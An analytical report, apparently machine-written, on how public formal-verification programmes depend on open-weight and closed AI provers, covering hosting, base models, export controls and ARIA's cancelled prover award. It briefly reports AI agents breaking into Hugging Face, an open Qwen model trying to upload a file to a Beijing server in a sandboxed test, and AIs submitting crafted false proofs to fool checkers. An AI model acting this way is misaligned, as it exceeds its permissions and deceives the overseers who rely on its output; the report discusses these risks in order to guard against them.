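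Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's processors to use it. Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* summarises a column in which Tobias Mann of The Register doubts that these promises are enough. Nvidia could keep the site open and still favour its own products with better documentation, earlier compatibility and more visibility. In February Hugging Face took on the team behind llama.cpp, a project for running models on local machines, so Nvidia's influence could extend to people who never use the site's online services.

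None of this can stop the programme from using a prover it has already saved. Leanstral's 238 gigabytes fit on one ordinary disk, so hosting is the easiest of these dependences to remove. If the programme wants to retrain a prover, it should also save the training data and the base model. Because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it should also record a checksum, a short code that shows whether a file has changed. The new owner then matters mainly when the programme wants to find a newer prover, or to run one on processors from a rival such as AMD.

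### Provers made from other provers

University researchers built Pythagoras-Prover largely with other people's models. They used the proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, the Goedel team's translator, and three Qwen models that wrote the simpler problems and the variants. The finished prover is a retrained Qwen model.

Goedel-Prover-V2 also started from Qwen, and it learned from proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek had built on its own general model. Both university provers therefore derive from models by the same two companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Building on these companies' models is common well beyond formal proof. Thorbecke wrote in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* in April 2026 that Qwen accounted for more than half of all downloads of open models and was the base researchers used most.

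Small groups can compete only because they build on models that larger laboratories have trained. But provers built on the same model can share a hidden fault. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover both build on Qwen, and nobody outside Alibaba can check what text Qwen was trained on. If that text included solutions to miniF2F, both provers' scores would be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

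A programme that relies on open models may also depend on the closed laboratories. Anthropic says it observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it links to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. It attributes them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, the maker of the GLM models. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Z.AI's plans who says that better safeguards against distillation are one reason its next flagship is late. If that's right, these safeguards slow the improvement of some open models, which also affects programmes that rely on them.

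### What full openness costs

NanoProof, published in October 2026, is a prover built without someone else's base model. Kripner and Straka started with an untrained network of 1 billion parameters and trained it on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. For the next 45 hours, it searched for proofs of about 97,000 machine-translated statements and trained on the proofs it found. Like AlphaProof, it builds a proof one tactic at a time.

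NanoProof solves 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts, while Pythagoras-Prover's best score is 93.0%. This 42-point gap overstates the performance lost to openness, because NanoProof is also tiny and cheap. Its final training run and evaluation took about 290 processor-hours, or roughly $1,000 at the H200 price used earlier, though it ran on older processors. With that run, NanoProof beat two closed provers of the same type, using about 90 times less computation than HyperTree Proof Search and 7 times less than ABEL.

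A closer comparison is BFS-Prover, which also works one tactic at a time but starts from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. It solves 72.95% of miniF2F, 22 points more than NanoProof. A common estimate for the number of operations needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens is 6ND. For the Qwen model behind BFS-Prover, Kripner and Straka get

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.6 × 10^23

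This is about 2,000 times their own total of 3.8 × 10^20. At the same price per operation, a programme would pay around $2 million to train a base model of that size. Data, staff and failed runs would add to the cost. A government could afford that, but it would get a model comparable to a small Qwen from 2024, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters.

The developers of Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover publish the proofs they trained on, so Kripner and Straka overgeneralize when they write that the stronger open-weight provers release neither their training data nor their pipeline. The developers can't publish the text that Qwen, their base model, was trained on. Releasing proof data therefore seems to reduce capability little, and most of the capability lost in making a prover fully open seems to come from giving up a base model made by someone else.

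Even NanoProof relies on Nvidia for its mathematical text, Project Numina for its translated statements and Hugging Face for hosting its Mathlib dataset, but anyone can save copies of all three. It also depends less on Nvidia's hardware than most provers do, since its reinforcement learning ran on AMD processors. A public body that needs to know exactly what went into its prover could start from NanoProof, but would have to accept much weaker results. Kripner and Straka say NanoProof isn't yet good enough for olympiad or Putnam problems.

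### If companies stop releasing base models

On 16 November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives money as the reason, because Chinese laboratories have far less funding than American ones and free models don't pay for large data centres.

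Open weights may also stop being free for some users. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) describes a plan for Alibaba to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn with the next open-weight Qwen.

Qwen4-Max being closed matters less for a programme that uses small provers than for one that wants a large open-weight model to plan long proofs. In April Alibaba said it would keep releasing models in "developer-friendly sizes", and provers such as Goedel-Prover-V2 use models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Alibaba plans a smaller Qwen4, and its licence will be a good test of that promise.

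Governments may restrict such models too. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists thresholds that include two trillion parameters and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models trained on "important data". Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold, while a 32-billion-parameter base model is about one-sixtieth of the threshold size.

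China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, and they were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The Straits Times reports that new open-source releases could get automatic licences. In the meantime exporters must register, although it isn't settled which activities this covers, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

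American rules could slow the same releases. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

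There are also signs that open releases will continue. Z.AI kept one model closed in the spring but released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). In March Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral and other companies to develop open models, and in July it joined Microsoft, Meta and others in a public letter against broad restrictions on open weights (Business Standard, *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*). Nvidia sells more processors when more organisations run their own models, so at least one rich company has a lasting commercial reason to fund open ones. Open base models are therefore unlikely to disappear completely. A programme is more likely to find that the largest models are closed, released late or subject to a licence.

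The harm from a complete stop would depend on the proof obligations. The best open-weight prover of August 2025 solved about a seventh as many PutnamBench problems as Leanstral 1.5 did less than a year later, and Hilbert's poor result with gpt-oss-120b suggests that a better harness would have recovered little of the difference. But gpt-oss-120b was still close behind the best closed models on short lemmas in June 2026. Old weights might therefore stay useful for routine repairs for years, provided the programme retrains them for new versions of Lean, though they would fall behind on hard theorems within months.

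### Proofs about a laboratory's own systems

Suppose a laboratory sells a robot controller and also supplies the proofs about it. It returns valid proofs for 92 of the 100 obligations. The other eight all concern what the robot does when a sensor fails. As with any supplier, the programme can't tell whether the laboratory failed to prove these eight, refuted some of them or never tried. Whatever the reason, the laboratory can truthfully advertise the controller as 92% verified.

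There seem to be no public examples yet of a laboratory supplying formal proofs about its own AI models. The closest evidence is how laboratories treat their results in mathematics. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI announced three results on 26 October. It released its model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on the speed of algorithms. It held back the output for the third, on Yang–Mills theory.

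OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold the proof, since the committee in charge of it says it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. But mathematicians who met in London three days later complained that this kind of secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. If a proof were about a commercial product, the laboratory would have money at stake as well as reputation, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it was being careful or hiding something.

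A programme can limit this discretion by writing the list of obligations itself, setting a deadline and publishing which ones remain unproved. Unlike contract terms, an open-weight prover also lets the programme try the missing eight without asking anyone. Even a prover much weaker than the closed ones is useful, because if it refutes one of the eight, the programme knows about the bug whether or not the laboratory reports it. This is probably the best reason for a public body to run its own prover.

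The makers of open-weight models have their own interests, and some of their choices stay in the weights after download. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Akin, China's draft rules would require an export licence for some AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technologies. Refuting a memory-safety obligation is a form of vulnerability discovery, so a future release might be worse at the task for which a programme wants an independent prover. Alibaba says it removed data on attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training but kept data on finding and fixing flaws, an approach that would do less damage to the model's ability to refute such obligations. A programme can test for these gaps by asking a model to refute obligations already known to be false.

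In October the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, Stan reports. Cohere competes with Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and one incident doesn't show what caused the behaviour. But it is easy to guard against such uploads by running the prover without an internet connection, since a local prover can work with Lean and a copy of the library.

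### Two competing suppliers

There is a strong argument that a programme doesn't need an open-weight prover to be independent, as long as it can buy proofs from at least two competing laboratories. It can send the same Lean file to either one and check the resulting proof with the Lean kernel, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier. If one laboratory raises its price, withdraws its model or hides a refutation, the programme can use the other. Competition may also help with conflicts of interest, because each laboratory has a reason to look for bugs that its rival left out of a report.

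If one supplier charges $5 for a proof and another would supply it for $9, the cheaper one can't raise its price much above $9 for long. When no other system can find the proof, the supplier can charge up to what the programme would have to pay its own engineers to write it by hand, which could be months of salary.

So the argument holds for obligations that at least two suppliers can prove. If one system proves a of n problems and another proves b, both must have proved at least a + b − n of them, even if their failures never overlap. Applied to scores from earlier in this comparison, this gives:

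| Obligations | Two suppliers with published results | Proved by both, at least |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 problems | HOA with GPT-5.6 (672), EasyProver with Claude (669) | 669 |
| PutnamBench, open weights only | Goedel-Architect with DeepSeek (642), Leanstral 1.5 (587) | 557 |
| 1,325 theorems about short Rust programs | Claude Opus 5.5 (all), GPT-6 Luna (86%) | about 1,140 |
| Lean Eval, 304 theorems | AxiomProver (264), HOA with GPT-5.6 (251) | 211 |
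| AEGIS, 2,000 properties | EasyProver (1,054), no other prover tested | none known |
| The Riemann Hypothesis | Claude, no second formal proof known | none known |

For competition problems and short programs, a buyer can choose between sources. Even a programme limited to open weights has two sources for at least 83% of PutnamBench. No second source is known for AEGIS, perhaps only because nobody has looked. But where one laboratory is far ahead, as with very long proofs, the buyer depends on it until others catch up. The most safety-critical theorem about a large system could easily be one of these cases.

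Two suppliers also have to be separate enough that one event is unlikely to remove both. Aleph has run on GPT-5.2, so a programme that bought from Aleph and OpenAI could have lost both at once. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover are both built on Qwen. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, but the same government can issue an order to both. A closed American model and a saved copy of Leanstral share far fewer risks, so they are a safer pair than two closed models with higher scores.

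Using a rival laboratory's model to avoid a conflict of interest is also hard in practice. A laboratory that has built a controller will rarely let a competitor read the code, and the programme may have promised to keep it secret. With a local prover, the programme can check the code without sharing it with a competitor.

A programme can measure its independence by sending a sample of its obligations to two unrelated suppliers and counting how many both can prove. It can then work on the rest. If only one supplier can prove a theorem, splitting the proof into short lemmas also helps, because engineers can check whether the second system can prove each lemma. If it can prove them all, the programme no longer needs the original supplier for most repairs, though it may still need that supplier for the next theorem that requires a new plan.

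## What did the UK's Safeguarded AI programme decide about building its own prover?

In November 2025 the UK's Safeguarded AI programme announced that it would not fund a new organisation to develop its own AI for proving that systems are safe. It had set aside £18 million for the organisation earlier that year. The £59 million programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up in 2022 to fund ambitious research. ARIA has published its original plans, its reasons for changing them and its new plans, so this is the best-documented case of a public programme deciding whether to build a prover.

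### The original design

David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, wanted to get useful work out of powerful AI without having to trust it. ARIA called its design for doing this a gatekeeper. If an operator wanted an AI controller for part of the power grid, experts would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe, with help from ordinary AI assistants. A more advanced AI, locked inside a secure facility, would then produce a controller and a certificate that the controller meets the specification. The operator would get both but have no access to the advanced AI.

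One group of teams would build the tools: a language for models, specifications and proofs, software to store and check them, and interfaces for the experts. Another group would apply the results in areas such as energy, transport and health care. The £18 million was for a third part, machine learning.

ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals asked the machine-learning team to train AI to do four tasks: write formal models of the world, reason from them consistently, verify that a plan is safe, and control a system safely. For verification, the AI could search for a proof and pass it to a separate checker. Where the model of the world was uncertain, the AI could instead estimate an upper limit on the probability that a plan would break the specification, and reject the plan if that limit was too high. A backup with stronger guarantees would take over from the controller whenever verification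 failed. Searching for formal proofs, as Leanstral and Aristotle do, was therefore part of one of the four tasks.

The call describes the team "forking a frontier model" and fine-tuning it in several ways in parallel, but it doesn't name a model. Forking a model requires its weights, or at least its owner's cooperation, so the team would have needed either an open-weight model or an agreement with a laboratory. ARIA's prover would have depended on someone else's base model, as Goedel-Prover-V2 depends on Qwen.

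### Security and governance

ARIA expected the finished AI to be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it set requirements for governance and security as well as technical skill. Only a British non-profit could receive the award. An AI company or a university could set one up, but the new body needed its own board, whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served society at large. The non-profit also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA's second call, in June 2025, required a secure environment for the technical work, with serious measures against leaks of model weights or algorithms. Applicants had up to 40 pages for questions about the organisation and up to 10 for the technical plan.

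The team also needed a process for deciding whether to release papers, weights or access through an interface. So even if the team had succeeded, it might have kept its prover closed despite its public-spirited aims, leaving other verification programmes unable to download it.

### Why ARIA cancelled the award

ARIA paid a handful of small teams from a £1 million budget to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, due on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would probably select no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

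Dalrymple's reason was that a dedicated team had become much less valuable, because he now expected many of the capabilities it would develop to "come online soon by default". Every new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend over the last four or five models.

The programme had already raised this possibility in its funding calls. It asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, taking into account general progress in AI as well as their own work. It also reserved the right to fund nobody.

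Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds a second reason in the 2026 thesis. The original programme was also meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By 2026 ARIA considered timely international agreement on this less likely, so it turned to making society more resilient.

### What the money pays for now

The table's sums for the original tools and applications come from *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice about the tools call, and from ARIA's first call for applications.

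| Part of the programme | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | £14.2 million for checking software and interfaces, with theory funded separately | a wider range of tools, with the £18 million added |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | cancelled |
| Applications | £5.4 million for about ten teams, then a planned £8.4 million | £20 million for cybersecurity, and no second phase for the earlier areas |

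The new tools are meant for many AI agents working at once. Ammann describes a database that accepts a theorem only with a proof that passes the checker. Each agent works on its own copy, and the database keeps both failed and successful attempts so that others can see what has been tried. Other teams are working on ways for people to inspect specifications and assumptions.

ARIA will release the tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI laboratories will train their models on them. He argues that a trusted kernel is much harder for models to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the kernel, but the laboratories would also need to strictly check the whole file to close the loophole that Meituan's prover found. If the plan works, ARIA will get better provers for its tools without paying to train them. The makers of open-weight provers can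 use the same material, though ARIA mostly addresses the large laboratories in its statements.

In May 2026 ARIA opened its cybersecurity call. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a piece of software for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and in the last week they review the results and choose the next target. One suggested target is a program that confines an AI agent, with a proof that the agent can never use a file, tool or network connection it has no permission for, even if an attacker controls it. By October, ARIA had funded eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices.

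These teams choose their own provers. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter in SoTA Letters in which Ammann invites applications, tells applicants to take "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". ARIA expects each team to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. Even if a pound bought only one dollar, £200,000 would pay for about 42,000 proofs at Claude Opus 5's average price on PutnamBench, or for several years of renting two H200 processors, which are enough to run Leanstral.

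### Was the forecast right?

Dalrymple's forecast was bolder than it may look now, because METR had measured software tasks in general, and being good at programming didn't guarantee being good at proof. The cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 specifications, for which a model has to write a program and its proof. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 44% in Verus, but only 27% in Lean.

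For proof search, the forecast soon came true. ARIA's team was due to start work at the beginning of 2026. That January, Aleph solved nearly all of PutnamBench, and by October EasyProver had done the same with NTP4VC. Both used general models. An £18 million team that had spent the year fine-tuning an older model would probably have been overtaken before it finished.

Open-weight systems improved quickly too. Goedel-Architect and Leanstral 1.5 both appeared by July 2026 without ARIA's money. This is a better argument for the cancellation than the one Dalrymple gave, because a programme could get a capable prover it controls without building one.

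There is much less evidence about the team's other tasks. Competition problems and short Rust programs don't test whether an AI can write a sound model of a power grid, estimate the probability of an accident or train a controller with a safety guarantee. Even for ordinary software, EasyProver failed to prove many of the AEGIS properties. Ammann is also investing in neural certificates, because conventional proofs about neural controllers may be too hard to find.

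ARIA also moved its applications towards cybersecurity, where the forecast was most likely to hold. It let the first projects in energy, health care and similar areas run to completion but cancelled their second phase. Cybersecurity is a good place to start because the threat is urgent and results come sooner. But success there won't show that general models can do everything the cancelled team was supposed to do.

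### DARPA and the developers of Lean

DARPA has also chosen to spread existing tools. In June 2025 it announced seed funding for defence companies to work with developers of formal-methods tools (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). The companies apply the tools, measure the effect and estimate how much work a full integration would take. Kathleen Fisher, who announced the scheme, said that DARPA was asking the companies to adopt "tried-and-true technology". Fisher had earlier led HACMS and has since become ARIA's chief executive. Daigle's report doesn't mention any AI models, so it doesn't show whether DARPA prefers open or closed ones.

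The Lean FRO made a choice closer to ARIA's. According to Ammann's letter, it used general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving for its verified version of zlib. Ammann cites this as a sign that existing models are ready for real software, but zlib is only one library, and the people who verified it know Lean better than almost anyone.

### What the forecast doesn't settle

A model that can write a proof may still be unavailable when a programme needs it. Neither Dalrymple's interview nor the 2026 thesis addresses what happens if a supplier withdraws a model, raises its price or refuses a customer. The thesis does discuss whether frontier models will stay reliable and steerable until 2030, but this concerns their behaviour rather than who may use them.

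ARIA comes closest to addressing access in an early 2026 programme update, which says that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper design was based on the assumption that the most dangerous AI might be withheld from the public, but companies were selling it. The later suspension of Fable and limits on Mythos and Astra made this less clear-cut.

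ARIA's teams are unusually exposed to such limits because they are mostly British and work on cybersecurity. An 18-day suspension like Fable's would take up more than 40% of the six weeks they have to build and verify a system. Their first cycle began in September, so the June suspension didn't affect them. They can switch to another model, since ARIA doesn't require them to use a particular one.

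The programme has done more on independence. The cybersecurity call states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for weak statements and rerun the checks. The attackers must come from a different organisation than the builders. The call also lists a verified proof kernel among its possible targets and identifies the threat as an AI that submits crafted false proofs. The call predates the kernel bugs of July 2026 by two months.

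None of these measures would reveal a refutation that a supplier withholds. That is a particular risk for targets such as the software that runs AI models, because the supplier may own that software.

The cancellation also left open who will maintain the tools in the long term. The machine-learning organisation was due to take over their maintenance in the autumn of 2027, shortly before the programme ends. Ammann lists long-term maintenance among the questions that ARIA is still trying to answer. If nobody updated these open-source tools, every team that relies on them would have a problem, whichever prover it uses.

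Some critics already think ARIA does too little for British technological independence. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that the agency has given more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture-capital projects, while ministers promise to reduce dependence on foreign technology. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain, and that its contracts with foreign organisations ensure the country benefits. The dispute is about the agency as a whole, not this award, but the cancelled organisation would have had to do most of its work in Britain, whereas a British team that pays to use Claude or GPT sends part of its grant to an American company.

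The government pursues independence in AI through other schemes. In December 2026 it announced the first two contracts from a £180 million programme to buy AI from British companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. One is for running AI across military systems, the other is for making computing cheaper, and neither pays for a prover.

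ARIA could measure how much its projects depend on closed models by trying Leanstral on obligations a team has already proved. Doing this for one eight-week cycle on two rented H200s would cost about $9,400, less than 5% of what ARIA expects a team to spend on computing in that time.
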